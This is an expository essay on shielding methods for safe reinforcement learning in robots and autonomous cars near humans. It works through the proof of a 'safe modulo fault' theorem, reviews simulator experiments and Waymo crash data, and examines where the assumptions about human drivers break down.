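In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) added shields to programs that learn by trial and error. They credit earlier work by Bloem and others with the idea of attaching a shield to a system to keep it safe while it runs. They compute their shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, by solving a game between the system and that environment. The computation has to account for future danger, since a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before it reaches the edge. To interfere as little as possible, the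 shield forbids an action only if that action could endanger safety.

Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019) point out in *MAMPS* that verifying safety for every state in advance soon becomes intractable when there are obstacles and other moving agents. Model predictive shielding checks only the state the robot is about to enter, by simulating the backup policy from there. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* outlines the usual safety proof, a short induction. The robot starts in a recoverable state, accepts a proposed action only if it leads to another recoverable state, and otherwise uses the backup policy, which never leaves the recoverable states.

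That simulation needs a model of everything that moves, and Inala and colleagues have no model of the person, so they check every sequence of actions from the person's backup set. The proof changes too, because a person who doesn't need to evade may do something else, and the state may then no longer be recoverable.

In the earlier example of two cars in a line, both travel at 10 metres per second, the robot in front brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the person behind brakes at 2 or more. The state is recoverable if the gap is at least 12.5 metres plus $d_{\text{safe}}$, so a gap of 13 metres is enough if we ignore $d_{\text{safe}}$. If the person then accelerates to 10.2 metres per second, which takes a tenth of a second at 2 metres per second squared, the required gap rises to 13.5 metres and the state is no longer recoverable. This isn't reckless if she can brake at 6 metres per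 second squared, because she can then stop within 9 metres and has a safe plan however hard she thinks the robot might brake. So a proof that covers her can't rely on recoverability alone.

### The theorem

The robot's policy $\pi_R$ must be safe modulo fault for a set of initial states $\mathcal{X}_0$. Under Definition III.6, this means that it produces a safe trajectory from every state in $\mathcal{X}_0$ with every human policy $\pi_H$ that satisfies Assumptions III.1, III.2 and III.3. The word "fault" means only that the definition excludes people who act outside the model, and it doesn't assign blame. Inala and colleagues make the designer responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers meet.

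A further assumption, III.8, requires every initial state to be a safe equilibrium state:

$$\mathcal{X}_0 \subseteq \mathcal{X}_{\text{eq}}.$$

By Theorem IV.2, the shielded policy $\pi_R$ is safe modulo fault if $F$, the function the check uses to compute the next set of states, over-approximates the dynamics.

### The proof

An acceptable plan, as before, is one that keeps both parties safe against every robot action the person anticipates. The proof shows that whenever it is the person's turn, she has an acceptable plan or the state is recoverable. Either is enough to make the current state safe. (Inala and colleagues phrase the second alternative in terms of the state at her next turn, but the steps are the same.)

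Both parties start at rest. If the planner's first action passes the check, the new state is recoverable, because the check passes only recoverable states. If the action fails, the robot brakes and so stays at rest, and an equilibrium state is recoverable.

After that, each round of moves goes in one of four ways:

| At the person's turn | What she does | If the planner's next action passes | If the robot takes its backup action |
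|---|---|---|---|
| She has an acceptable plan | She begins an acceptable plan (III.1) | The new state is recoverable | She still has an acceptable plan (III.2) |
| She has none, but the state is recoverable | She takes an action from her backup set (III.3) | The new state is recoverable | The new state is recoverable |

When the planner's action passes, the check alone does the work. The two entries in the last column need an argument.

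Take the person with an acceptable plan $\vec{u}_H^*$. Her move leads from $x'$ to a safe state $x$, since a step into an unsafe state would have made the plan worth minus infinity. The robot's backup action then leads to $x'_+$. Her plan had already allowed for this action (III.2), so the rest of it, $\tilde{u}_H$, satisfies

$$-\infty < J_H(x', \vec{u}_H^*) \le r_H(x', u_{H,0}^*, x) + \gamma\, J_H(x'_+, \tilde{u}_H).$$

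The reward $r_H$ is never plus infinity and $\gamma$ is positive, so $J_H(x'_+, \tilde{u}_H)$ must be above minus infinity. The rest of her plan is therefore acceptable at her next turn.

Now suppose the state is recoverable and the person has no acceptable plan. By Assumption III.3, she takes one of her backup actions. The definition of a recoverable state covers all of them, so the state after her move is safe. If the robot also takes its backup action, any future in which both keep taking backup actions is the remainder of a future the definition already covered. It stays safe and reaches equilibrium one step sooner, after which nothing changes, so the new state is recoverable with the same horizon $k$. The printed lemma is stated for any action the shielded robot takes, but its proof covers only the backup action. A separate lemma covers planner actions that pass the check.

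One of the two alternatives holds at the start, and every round leads to one of them again, so the trajectory never leaves the safe set.

#### Where the third assumption is needed

A person who has an acceptable plan can lose it only if the robot does something she did not anticipate. The argument for the backup action applies to any anticipated action, because her plan already allowed for all of them. Assumption III.3 therefore matters only at the start and after the robot has surprised her. The planner may well surprise her, since the robot does not know what she anticipates. But the shield lets an unanticipated action through only if every evasive action in her backup set would then keep both parties safe.

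Suppose the robot changes lanes unexpectedly and puts a driver in the position described earlier, 5 metres behind it at 20 metres per second. She is afraid the robot will make an emergency stop, and she has no acceptable plan. The state is recoverable because her evasive braking is harder than the robot's gradual braking.

The proof needs Assumption III.3 at this step, because without it she might do anything. For example, she could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared while the robot brakes at 2, and the gap would close in about 1.4 seconds. Under the assumption, she brakes and both cars stop safely.

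The lane change in the example is safe modulo fault, so the guarantee permits it, even though most drivers would call it rude and many would call it dangerous.

### What the theorem covers

The guarantee holds indefinitely, even though the check covers only the next $k$ steps, because each round of moves restores the conditions required for the next round. It involves no probabilities, and it applies to every human reward function that satisfies Assumption III.1.

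The theorem also holds for any planner, including one that saves time by making people give way. This generality helps a designer who finds the override too abrupt. Many safety supervisors replace a rejected action with the closest safe one instead of a fixed backup. According to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), advanced systems typically make such small corrections where they can and switch to another mode, such as emergency braking, only in critical cases. A robot with this shield could run ISREC on several candidate actions, such as braking lightly or steering a little less, and take its backup action only if all of them fail. The theorem would still apply, because a program that searches for an acceptable candidate is itself a planner.

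### What it leaves out

#### Moving starts and measurement errors

The proof requires both parties to start at rest. A robot car on a motorway meets new drivers at 30 metres per second, so none of these encounters meets that condition. Zhang and colleagues make a similar restriction, on the grounds that safety cannot be guaranteed in general from an arbitrary moving start.

The restriction is stronger than the proof requires. The induction can begin whenever the person has an acceptable plan or the joint state is recoverable, and the robot can test recoverability itself. The guarantee in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) starts this way. The paper's filter looks for a sequence of actions that brings the robot safely to a stop, and if the filter accepts the planner's first action, the guarantee holds from then on. For a robot among people, the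 guarantee for each new driver would begin once a recoverability check that includes her has passed. If she comes into view too close for the check to pass, the theorem does not cover the encounter unless she already has an acceptable plan.

#### Errors in measurement

The theorem assumes that the joint state $x$ is known and the dynamics $f$ are correct. The designer can widen the starting set to allow for bounded sensor errors, but a person the sensors miss is not in the state, so the guarantee does not cover them.

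#### Progress

Definition III.6 does not require progress, so the theorem does not rule out a shield that rejects every useful action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* states that the shield must guarantee safety but need only try to use the planner's actions often. The shield of Inala and colleagues also lacks the minimum interference that Alshiekh and colleagues obtain, because it considers only one evasive action for the robot and its sets contain states that nobody can reach.

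Under the interval rules, a driver at 10 metres per second who may brake at only 2 metres per second squared could end up anywhere within 25 metres of her current position. If cars pass at that speed less than 50 metres apart, every point on the road is within some car's range. A robot trying to join from a side road would then have to wait until the traffic ended. Sets that extend only in front of each car would help a good deal.

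Stopping can also cause harm that the safe set does not represent. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a survey of incidents involving autonomous vehicles, first responders and people with accessibility needs, argues that a stopped vehicle may still obstruct others, so stopping is not equivalent to safety. An autonomous car that stops in front of a fire engine is at a safe equilibrium by the definition used here. The designer can forbid stopping in particular places, as Inala and colleagues did at an intersection, but must think of those places in advance.

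#### People outside the assumptions

The theorem gives no guarantee for a person who has not noticed the robot. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) addresses this case with a planner that learns, from the person's movements, a yes-or-no variable for whether she is aware of the danger. If she seems unaware of the robot, or unwilling to help keep the encounter safe, the planner predicts her actions accordingly. It was tested in simulation and on a small mobile robot with an arm, and it offers only probabilistic safety. A designer could add such a planner beneath the shield. The theorem would still hold for everyone who meets its assumptions, and the planner would give other people some protection, although the shield might brake when the planner had rightly chosen to swerve.

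### Several people and several robots

The theorem concerns one robot and one person. Many safety filters are difficult to extend to several people, because a robot may be able to avoid each person individually but not all of them together.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with simulated air taxis. Two taxis that start near the edge of their pairwise safe set avoid each other. When a third joins, every pair is still in its own safe set and all three try to avoid one another, yet they come closer than the safety distance. Researchers call such a starting point a leaky corner. Turning away from one taxi means turning towards another, and none can stop, because they need at least 60 knots to stay in the air.

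Choi and colleagues prove that an agent can avoid this conflict if every pair it belongs to is safe when both cooperate, and if at most one other agent is close enough to cause a violation by acting as badly as possible. The result applies only to the first agent. The others may still get in one another's way as they evade, and ruling that out for every combination remains an open problem.

Recent work still faces this difficulty. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a filter that kept a drone clear of five other moving drones in an experiment where drones using two comparison filters collided. But the paper acknowledges that several obstacles could together block every escape route, even if the filter assessed each one perfectly. Wu (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, finds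 that with three or more robots, the pairwise safe sets contain states in which a collision is unavoidable.

The shield of Inala and colleagues largely avoids leaky corners, which arise when the robot needs one manoeuvre to avoid one neighbour and a different manoeuvre to avoid another. Its backup action is fixed, so every check tests the same manoeuvre. If the robot can brake safely with respect to each person separately, it can brake safely with respect to all of them, and the computing time grows only linearly with the number of people. However, the robot must also avoid states where braking would fail but another manoeuvre would work.

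The assumptions about people are harder to extend. A driver might follow the robot closely and rely on moving into the next lane if it brakes. Her plan is acceptable until a motorcyclist draws level with her. She then has no acceptable plan. She brakes, but the state may not be recoverable, so the proof fails. To cover this case, a designer would have to assume that each person also allows for what the other people may do. Ruling out a crash between two drivers behind a braking robot would also require the safe set to include the distances between people.

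The case of two robots that both use the shield is easier, provided that each robot's backup action is in the set the other allows for. After either robot's planner passes a check, both robots can stop safely by taking their backup actions. If a later action fails its check, the robot that proposed it takes its backup action instead, and both can still stop safely. Safety therefore follows by ordinary induction, without considering what either robot anticipates.

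If one computer controls all the robots, it can decide which to override. Zhang and colleagues switch robots to their backup actions one group at a time, rather than treating the team as a single robot, which would make every robot brake whenever one was in danger. In their example, the middle robot of three is about to hit an obstacle, so the algorithm makes it brake. The robot on the right would then run into it and has to brake too, while the one on the left carries on. If switching a few robots does not work, they all brake. Zhang and colleagues prove that a team that starts from rest stays safe indefinitely. For systems with a finite number of states, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) replaces the central shield with one for each agent. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for one agent may rely on what the others guarantee.

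### Planning with the shield in mind

A planner that doesn't account for the shield keeps proposing actions that the shield rejects. Each override may cause hard braking or a sharp swerve, so the robot's actual path can be much worse than either a bold or a cautious path would have been.

*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) has the planner account for future overrides. Its shield uses a safe set $\Omega$ and a safe policy $\pi^s$ that keeps the state in $\Omega$ whatever the person does, both computed by backward reachability under the worst-case human model. The shield replaces the planner's proposed action with the one from $\pi^s$ if any physically possible human action could take the state out of $\Omega$ when the robot takes the proposed action.

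The planner uses the noisily rational model instead, and updates its beliefs about the person's aims and about $\beta$ as it watches her. It chooses a policy $\pi$ that minimises the expected cost

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell^R(x_k, u^R_k) + \ell^R_F(x_N)\right], \quad \text{where } u^R_k = \text{shield}\big(x_k,\, \pi_k(x_k, b_k)\big).$$

Here $\ell^R$ is the cost of one step, $\ell^R_F$ the cost of the final state, and $b_k$ the robot's belief about the person at step $k$. The definition of $u^R_k$ is important because it makes the planner count the cost of the action that the robot will actually take after any override.

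Suppose the robot is behind a slow driver, and waiting carries a penalty of 4 for lost time and comfort. Overtaking now carries no penalty unless she drifts across, which would trigger an emergency manoeuvre with a penalty of 30. A planner that ignores the shield compares 0 with 4 and overtakes. If the probability that she drifts is 20 per cent, a planner that accounts for the override compares an expected penalty of 6 with 4 and waits. At 10 per cent, the expected penalty for overtaking falls to 3, so it overtakes.

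Solving the full problem exactly is infeasible, so Hu and colleagues tried two approximations. One assumes that the robot's uncertainty about the person will vanish after the next step, so most of the computing can be done in advance. The other builds a tree of a few likely futures, with at most 70 nodes, and takes about 60 milliseconds per decision on a laptop. The tree only approximates the shield, but this cannot make the robot unsafe because the real shield still checks every action.

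They tested both on overtaking and at an intersection, each time with 50 human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. All the planners used the same shield and the same method of inferring the driver's intentions. On average, SHARP improved performance by at least 16 per cent over a planner that penalised likely collisions but ignored overrides. In one overtaking run, the version with the tree predicted that the driver would move to the right, stayed behind her until she did, and passed without an override.

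The recorded drivers could not react to the robot, and SHARP's planner also assumes that people do not react. In a third test, a simulated driver adjusted her speed to the traffic and changed lanes at random, and SHARP still did better than the comparison planner. Hu and colleagues note that the theory extends to several people if the robot treats them as one person with a joint state, but that the computation then grows exponentially.

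Anticipating overrides reduces the performance lost to a worst-case shield, but it does not enlarge $\Omega$, so the robot may still have nowhere to go in a narrow corridor. The planning method also works with other shields, so a designer could combine it with the shield of Inala and colleagues. The planner would then predict when ISREC was likely to fail, and a wrong prediction would waste time without affecting the guarantee.

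### Filters that learn about the person

*Safety with Agency* (2025) distinguishes this kind of planning from filters that adjust their limits as the robot becomes more certain about the person. In its racing application, a human driver takes the place of the planner. The filter has no explicit model of what she intends and changes her actions as little as possible.

Hu (2026) develops an adjustable filter in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*. The robot has a list of hypotheses about the person, each with its own range of actions. In the main example, someone crossing a road may be a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, or a Segway rider, who moves at up to 8 metres per second in one direction. The filter protects against every action allowed by any hypothesis whose probability is above a threshold, which is 20 per cent in this example. Once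 the probability of a Segway rider falls below that threshold, the robot can ignore the faster movements. The safety calculation includes how the robot's beliefs will change, so the robot can count on information it does not have yet.

If the calculations are exact, this filter is safe as long as the person's actual action always lies within the range the robot has inferred. Hu calls this condition the Inference Hypothesis. It serves much the same purpose as the assumptions of Inala and colleagues, but the range changes from moment to moment and depends on the robot's inference.

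In 1,000 simulated trials against a hostile opponent, the filter kept the robot safe in 94.3 per cent, compared with 77.7 per cent for a filter that allowed for every action at all times. The robot also completed its task in 99.8 per cent of trials, compared with 37.6 per cent with the second filter. The second filter makes the safer assumption in theory, but both filters used neural networks to approximate the calculation, and the networks give no guarantee of their own. The opponent also learned to exploit the inference by moving in ways that kept the robot undecided between the hypotheses.

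Hu therefore certifies the filter by simulation. If $k$ of $N$ independent trials end in failure, and

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta,$$

then the true failure rate is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$ (where $\beta$ no longer measures rationality). The left-hand side is the probability of seeing so few failures if the true rate were $\epsilon$. With 438 failures in 20,000 trials and $\beta = 10^{-5}$, the certified safety rate was 97.34 per cent. The robot's inference had gone wrong in only 475 of those trials, but 338 of them ended in failure.

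Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would hold, and certified the filter only for states where the classifier predicted that it would. Failures fell to 107 and the certified rate rose to 99.21 per cent. The classifier rejected about 5 per cent of starting states, and in those the robot would have to hand over control or use a more cautious filter.

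The certificate applies to encounters of up to ten seconds with the specific opponent simulated. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent did, which seems likely but is not part of the theorem. Even in the trusted region, the robot's inference about the person was wrong in 101 of the 107 failures, so the filter's safety still depends mostly on whether that inference is correct.

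## Testing with people and finding where the assumption fails

The theorem covers everyone who satisfies the three assumptions, but it cannot show how many people do. Inala and colleagues tested the shield in a driving simulator, first with simulated people and then with real ones, to find out how it performs in practice.

### The experiments

The tests used three tasks in which the robot and people compete for the same piece of road. In the merge, the robot and the people arrive in separate lanes that join. In the crossing, they approach an intersection from different directions. In the unprotected left turn, the robot has to cross the path of people driving straight on.

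They compared three planners. The aggressive planner heads for the goal as fast as it can and ignores people. The cross-entropy planner tries many action sequences, keeps the ones that score best and searches again near those. Its score rewards progress and heavily penalises collisions, which it predicts by assuming each person will keep her current velocity. The third planner is the aggressive one with the shield added.

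The simulated people follow the social force model, which was made for pedestrians. Imaginary forces pull each person towards her goal and push her away from the robot, other people and walls. Each result with simulated people is an average over 100 runs. In the tests with real people, 18 users drove a simulated car with the arrow keys. Inala and colleagues asked them to put safety first, but drive aggressively and try to reach their goal before the robot.

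| Robot's planner | With simulated people | With real people |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Unsafe in a very large share of runs, and fast | Frequently unsafe, and the fastest |
| Cross-entropy | Sometimes unsafe, and much slower | The safest, and much slower than the shielded planner |
| Aggressive with shield | Safe in every run, and only slightly slower than without the shield | Somewhat less safe than the cross-entropy planner, but much faster |

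The shielded planner was safer and faster than the cross-entropy planner with simulated people, but with real people it was faster and less safe. Inala and colleagues claim in the heading for the second result that the method "ensures safety for real humans", which the text below it contradicts. In a shorter workshop version, they more accurately describe the shielded planner as "almost as safe" as the cross-entropy planner.

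### Why the result fell short of the theorem

If a run is unsafe, one of the theorem's conditions did not hold in that run, most likely an assumption about the person, so the run does not refute the theorem.

The tuning made this likely, because Inala and colleagues had made the backup actions only just cautious enough for the simulated people. The perfect score with those people is therefore largely a result of the tuning, which left little margin for anyone who behaved differently. Even without the tuning, 100 safe runs out of 100 would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent.

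The simulated people also never look away, and the forces act on them at every time step. A real user takes time to notice what the robot is doing, decide what to do and press a key, and the robot's check leaves out this delay. Suppose she is travelling at 10 metres per second and the check relies on her braking at 2 metres per second squared, which stops her in 25 metres. If she takes a second to react, she has 15 metres left and must brake at 3.3 metres per second squared to stop in the same place.

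This may be why the cross-entropy planner did better with real people. It plans to stay out of the way of someone who keeps going, so a late reaction matters less. The aggressive planner with the shield uses whatever room the check allows, and the check allows more when it assumes the person will brake.

More cautious settings would probably make the shield safer but slow the robot down, and Inala and colleagues don't report by how much. It would be better to run both planners at several settings and compare their speeds at the same level of safety.

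The sample was also small. If one person in 20 behaved in a way that made the shield fail, a group of 18 users would have a 40 per cent chance of including no such person. With so few people, a modest difference in safety between two planners may be due to chance.

It's hard to say whether the users were easier or harder for the robot to deal with than real drivers. They were instructed to put safety first, which more or less meant satisfying Assumption III.1, and they had nothing to attend to except the screen. But they were also racing the robot, and a crash could not hurt them.

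### People who do not see the robot or react too late

On real roads, many people are not watching the robot. A February 2026 report to NHTSA describes a driverless Waymo that was stopped in a queue at a red light in Orlando when a car hit it from behind. The Waymo was already stationary, which is all that a braking backup action could have achieved. A driver who hits a stationary queue has either not noticed it or reacted too late, and the theorem covers neither case.

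*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) estimated how often such crashes happen by comparing driverless Waymos with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. It left out motorways and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymos were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars, and ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often.

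If cautious driving by Waymos had provoked many extra rear-end crashes, the first figure would probably show an increase. But the comparison is based on few crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the insurers' institute that did the study, reports 64 driverless Waymo crashes of all types in about 50 million miles. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

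*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't require mileage, so it can include other operators. The measure is the number of rear-end crashes in which a vehicle strikes another, divided by the number in which it is struck. This ratio is 1 for human drivers. For automated vehicles it was 0.121 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.23), so they were struck about eight times for each time they struck another vehicle.

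The figures of Teoh and colleagues suggest that most of this imbalance arises because the robots so rarely hit the car in front, not because people constantly drive into them. A 91 per cent reduction in striking and a 40 per cent reduction in being struck give a ratio of 0.09/0.60, or 0.15. The two studies draw on the same federal crash reports, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

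Jang also considers whether abrupt braking makes people run into automated vehicles. Jang sees no sign of this in rear-end crashes, where 52 per cent of the automated vehicles were stationary at impact, compared with 65 per cent of human-driven ones. The evidence is weak because a vehicle hit while still braking does not count as stationary.

These data show how often people crash into cautious automated cars, but they do not test the shield, since Waymo uses its own software. At an average speed of 10 metres per second, 50 million miles is about 800 million ten-second stretches. If violations of the assumptions caused even one in eight of the 64 crashes, that would be about one crash per $10^8$ stretches, which is the highest failure rate that Cheng and colleagues would accept. Violations that did not end in a crash would add to that rate.

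### People who do not expect the robot's action

Assumption III.2 requires the driver behind to allow for gradual braking at any time, including just after a traffic light turns green. Several Waymo reports suggest that drivers don't always do this. In one report to NHTSA, a Waymo moved off on green and then stopped for a pedestrian on a crossing. In another, a Waymo moved off and stopped to let oncoming traffic pass before a left turn. In a third, from San Francisco in February 2026, a Waymo slowed for a queue. Each time, a car that had been waiting behind the Waymo also moved off and ran into it.

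These drivers may have expected the Waymo to keep going, or they may have been looking at the light. The reports don't include how hard the Waymo braked, so they don't show that drivers fail to expect gradual braking in particular. They also come from Waymo itself.

In their draft, Inala and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that human drivers sometimes stop in the middle of the road to pick up or drop off passengers, so other drivers should be used to slowing down for a stopped car. The argument is reasonable for a car that slows down in moving traffic, but less convincing for one that has just started moving, when the driver behind has a small gap and is also speeding up.

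A designer could test this by having a person follow the robot in a simulator and making the robot take its backup action shortly after it moves off. If many people hit it, the designer needs a gentler backup action at low speed or a planner that keeps the robot stopped until it can move off and keep going.

### People who test or exploit a cautious robot

Suppose a pedestrian has learned that robot cars always brake for her. A robot approaching at 10 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop. She steps out when it is 13 metres away, the robot brakes, and nobody gets hurt. She satisfies the assumptions because her plan is safe if the robot takes its backup action, which is to brake.

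The guarantee still holds when people exploit the robot in this way, but they hold up its progress. As people become more confident that the robot will yield, they anticipate fewer other actions from it, so more plans become acceptable to them. If everyone at a busy crossing behaves like this, the robot may never get through. People who do this also leave little room for error. If the pedestrian misjudges the distance and steps out at 12 metres, gradual braking is no longer enough.

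The assumptions don't cover someone who wants a collision. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of crash reports, describes an apparently deliberate case. An SUV driver cut off a Waymo, which stopped. The driver then reversed into it, pulled forward and reversed into it again. This violates Assumption III.1 and the car model, in which cars cannot reverse.

Crash reports are poor evidence of milder exploitation, because cutting in front of a robot that brakes in time leaves no crash to report. When there is a crash, the motive is usually unclear. Understanding AI also counted three cases in which a car turned left across a moving Waymo's path. Those drivers may have expected the Waymo to brake, or they may have misjudged the gap. To measure exploitation, an operator would have to search its logs for encounters that ended safely and compare how closely people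 cut in front of robots with how closely they cut in front of human drivers.

### When each side counts on the other

Inala and colleagues illustrate their method with two runs at an intersection. In the first, the robot goes ahead of the person because a responsible driver would brake slightly to let it through. In the second, the person gets there first, and the shield makes the robot brake and let her cross.

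Small differences in timing can decide which of these happens. Suppose the robot is at rest 1 metre short of a driver's path, and the driver is 28 metres from the crossing, travelling at 10 metres per second. The robot accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and must travel 8 metres to get clear, which takes 2.83 seconds. The driver would reach the crossing after 2.8 seconds, so one of them has to give way.

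The robot can start moving at once because it could still stop before reaching her path. After about 0.8 seconds, it would end up in her way even if it braked immediately at 4 metres per second squared. If its reachable sets are exact, the check now passes only if she can stop short of the crossing by braking at 2 metres per second squared, the minimum rate in her backup set. If she has been braking at that rate, she must have started within the first 0.3 seconds for the check to pass. If the check fails, the robot brakes.

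A driver who takes a second to react has not slowed down by then. She sees the robot stop just as she starts to brake for it. If she continues, she has braked unnecessarily. If she brakes harder to let it through, the check may pass again and the robot may set off, possibly just when she has decided to go. The driver and the robot can keep misreading each other even when both satisfy the assumptions. Any driver following the robot also has to react to a car that starts and immediately stops, as the Waymos did in the green-light crashes.

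The main danger is that neither the robot nor the person brakes. Suppose the robot moves into a person's path because its check relies on her braking, and she keeps going because she expects it to get out of the way. Assumption III.3 requires an attentive person to brake once she sees no plan that is certain to be safe. If she keeps waiting for the robot to give way, she violates the assumption, and the robot may be unable to clear her path in time.

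The assumptions do not include right-of-way rules, but a designer can reduce this problem by adding them to the planner. A driver on the main road would then not have to brake for a robot that pulls out of a side street, and the theorem would still hold.

### Whether the robot shifts the burden onto people

A robot that relies on the other driver to brake so it can go first saves time by slowing her down. People can fairly complain that such a robot makes them do the work of avoiding collisions, even if it never hits anyone.

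This complaint applies more strongly to the draft, where Inala and colleagues wrote that if one party fails to take the expected actions and an accident follows, it is reasonable to consider that party at fault. In the later version, they dropped this claim and said that "fault" does not imply blame.

That answers an objection about blame after a crash, but not one about who has to brake when there is no crash. The experiments do not settle the second objection either, because Inala and colleagues report how long the robot took to reach its goal but not how long the people took. The robot may have gained some of its speed by slowing them down.

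More caution does not necessarily fix this. In *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, Geldenbott and Leung (2024) simulated a person and a robot approaching each other almost head-on. One robot froze when a collision seemed imminent, so the person had to do most of the avoiding. Another, steered by the social force model, moved aside so late that the person swerved sharply.

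Crash data suggest a similar problem on the road. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles. Some of the automated vehicles were probably waiting in traffic, but others may have stopped where drivers had to steer round them.

Geldenbott and Leung measure inconvenience by comparing a path with the one that the same party would take if nobody else were there:

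$$J_{\text{incon}} = \frac{c(\text{actual path}) - c(\text{ideal path})}{c(\text{ideal path})},$$

where $c$ combines things such as distance travelled and changes in speed. Their planner limits the robot's inconvenience to 0.2, so that it does not give up too much and freeze. It also makes the robot act early, by raising the cost of its planned actions by 5 per cent for each step of 0.1 seconds into the future. A turn 2.5 seconds ahead therefore costs about 3.4 times as much as the same turn now, so the robot turns sooner and the person can see which way it will pass.

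In their simulations, this planner shared the avoidance more evenly than the robots that froze or moved late, and the two parties stayed more than a metre apart. It only penalises collisions, so it can't guarantee avoiding them by itself, but it could replace the aggressive planner beneath the shield. A tester could also apply the formula to the person. If $c$ is travel time and a 10-second crossing takes her 13 seconds with the robot there, her inconvenience is 0.3. Reporting that number next to the robot's travel time would show whether the robot was saving time by delaying her.

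### Finding a violated assumption in the logs

After an unsafe run, the tester first has to confirm that the robot started from a state the theorem covers, that its sensors reported positions and speeds correctly, that the real vehicles stayed inside the computed sets, and that the robot took its backup action whenever the check failed. If all of this holds, the theorem implies that the person violated an assumption at some point in the run.

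The tester can find many violations without knowing what the person wanted or which robot actions she anticipated. A moment in the log proves a violation if two conditions hold:

- Her action was not in the human backup action set.
- After that action, nothing she could do would have kept both parties safe if the robot had taken its backup action from then on.

To see why, suppose she had an acceptable plan. Under Assumption III.1 she would have followed one, and under Assumption III.2 that plan would have been safe against the robot's backup action. The second condition rules this out. If she had no acceptable plan, then under Assumption III.3 she had to take an action from the backup set, which the first condition rules out.

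For example, suppose a robot travelling at 10 metres per second has a backup action that brakes at 4 metres per second squared. A driver behind it is holding a speed of 15 metres per second and has no room to swerve. If she can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, she needs a gap of at least 6.25 metres to avoid a collision when the robot brakes. If the log shows a gap of 5 metres, she has violated an assumption, even if the robot never braked and there was no collision.

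The result depends on how well her brakes work. If she could brake at 9 metres per second squared, a gap of 2.5 metres would be enough, and the same log would not show that she had entered an unsafe state. To avoid wrongly concluding that she had, a tester should assume the best brakes she could plausibly have and allow for measurement errors in her favour.

This test misses a driver who brakes hard just in front of the robot, because hard braking may be in the backup set. The theorem's proof shows that a person who has complied so far either has an acceptable plan or is in a recoverable state. If the state was not recoverable, she must have had an acceptable plan, so an action that made a collision with a gently braking robot unavoidable was a violation, even if she was braking. The tester needs to calculate exactly whether the state was recoverable, because the robot's own check also fails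 in some recoverable states.

The log does not show whether the person failed to see the robot, did not expect it to brake, or took the risk deliberately. In a simulator, the tester can track the person's eyes and ask them afterwards. On the road, testers can at least count violations across a large fleet. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. Near misses in such logs would reveal more about the assumptions than crashes, which are much rarer.

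### What the robot can fall back on

A robot could run the same test while driving, but it would often confirm a violation too late to act on it. Suppose a driver approaches a stationary robot at 15 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. She can still stop until she is 18.75 metres away, so until then she has not violated the assumption. If she never brakes, she hits the robot 1.25 seconds later. In that time, a robot that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared can move only 2.3 metres, and the Waymo in the Orlando queue probably had nowhere to go.

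The robot therefore has to respond before it is certain that the assumption has failed. Confidence-aware prediction can help, because it widens the forecast when the model starts to predict a person's behaviour poorly. A driver who has not begun to slow down at 40 metres, where most people would, may still be planning to brake hard, but the robot loses little by leaving her more room.

The robot can also enlarge her backup set for the next few seconds, for instance by allowing her to hold her speed for two more seconds before she brakes. If the check passes with the larger set, the guarantee applies again, as long as her behaviour now fits that set. If it fails, the usual response is to brake, but braking may be the worst choice when she is coming from behind. The robot then needs a separate emergency planner that may also steer or accelerate. This planner should run only when the evidence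 against the normal assumptions is strong, because it gives up the guarantee for a person who would have braked in time.

Contact may be acceptable when a robot moves slowly and gently enough. Li's (2025) doctoral thesis defines safety as either avoiding a collision or making only low-impact contact, so a robot does not have to freeze when the person's next move is uncertain. In robot-assisted dressing tasks, this approach cut the time needed by 78 per cent without compromising safety. A car at traffic speed cannot make harmless contact, but a light indoor robot could slow down until any remaining contact would be harmless.
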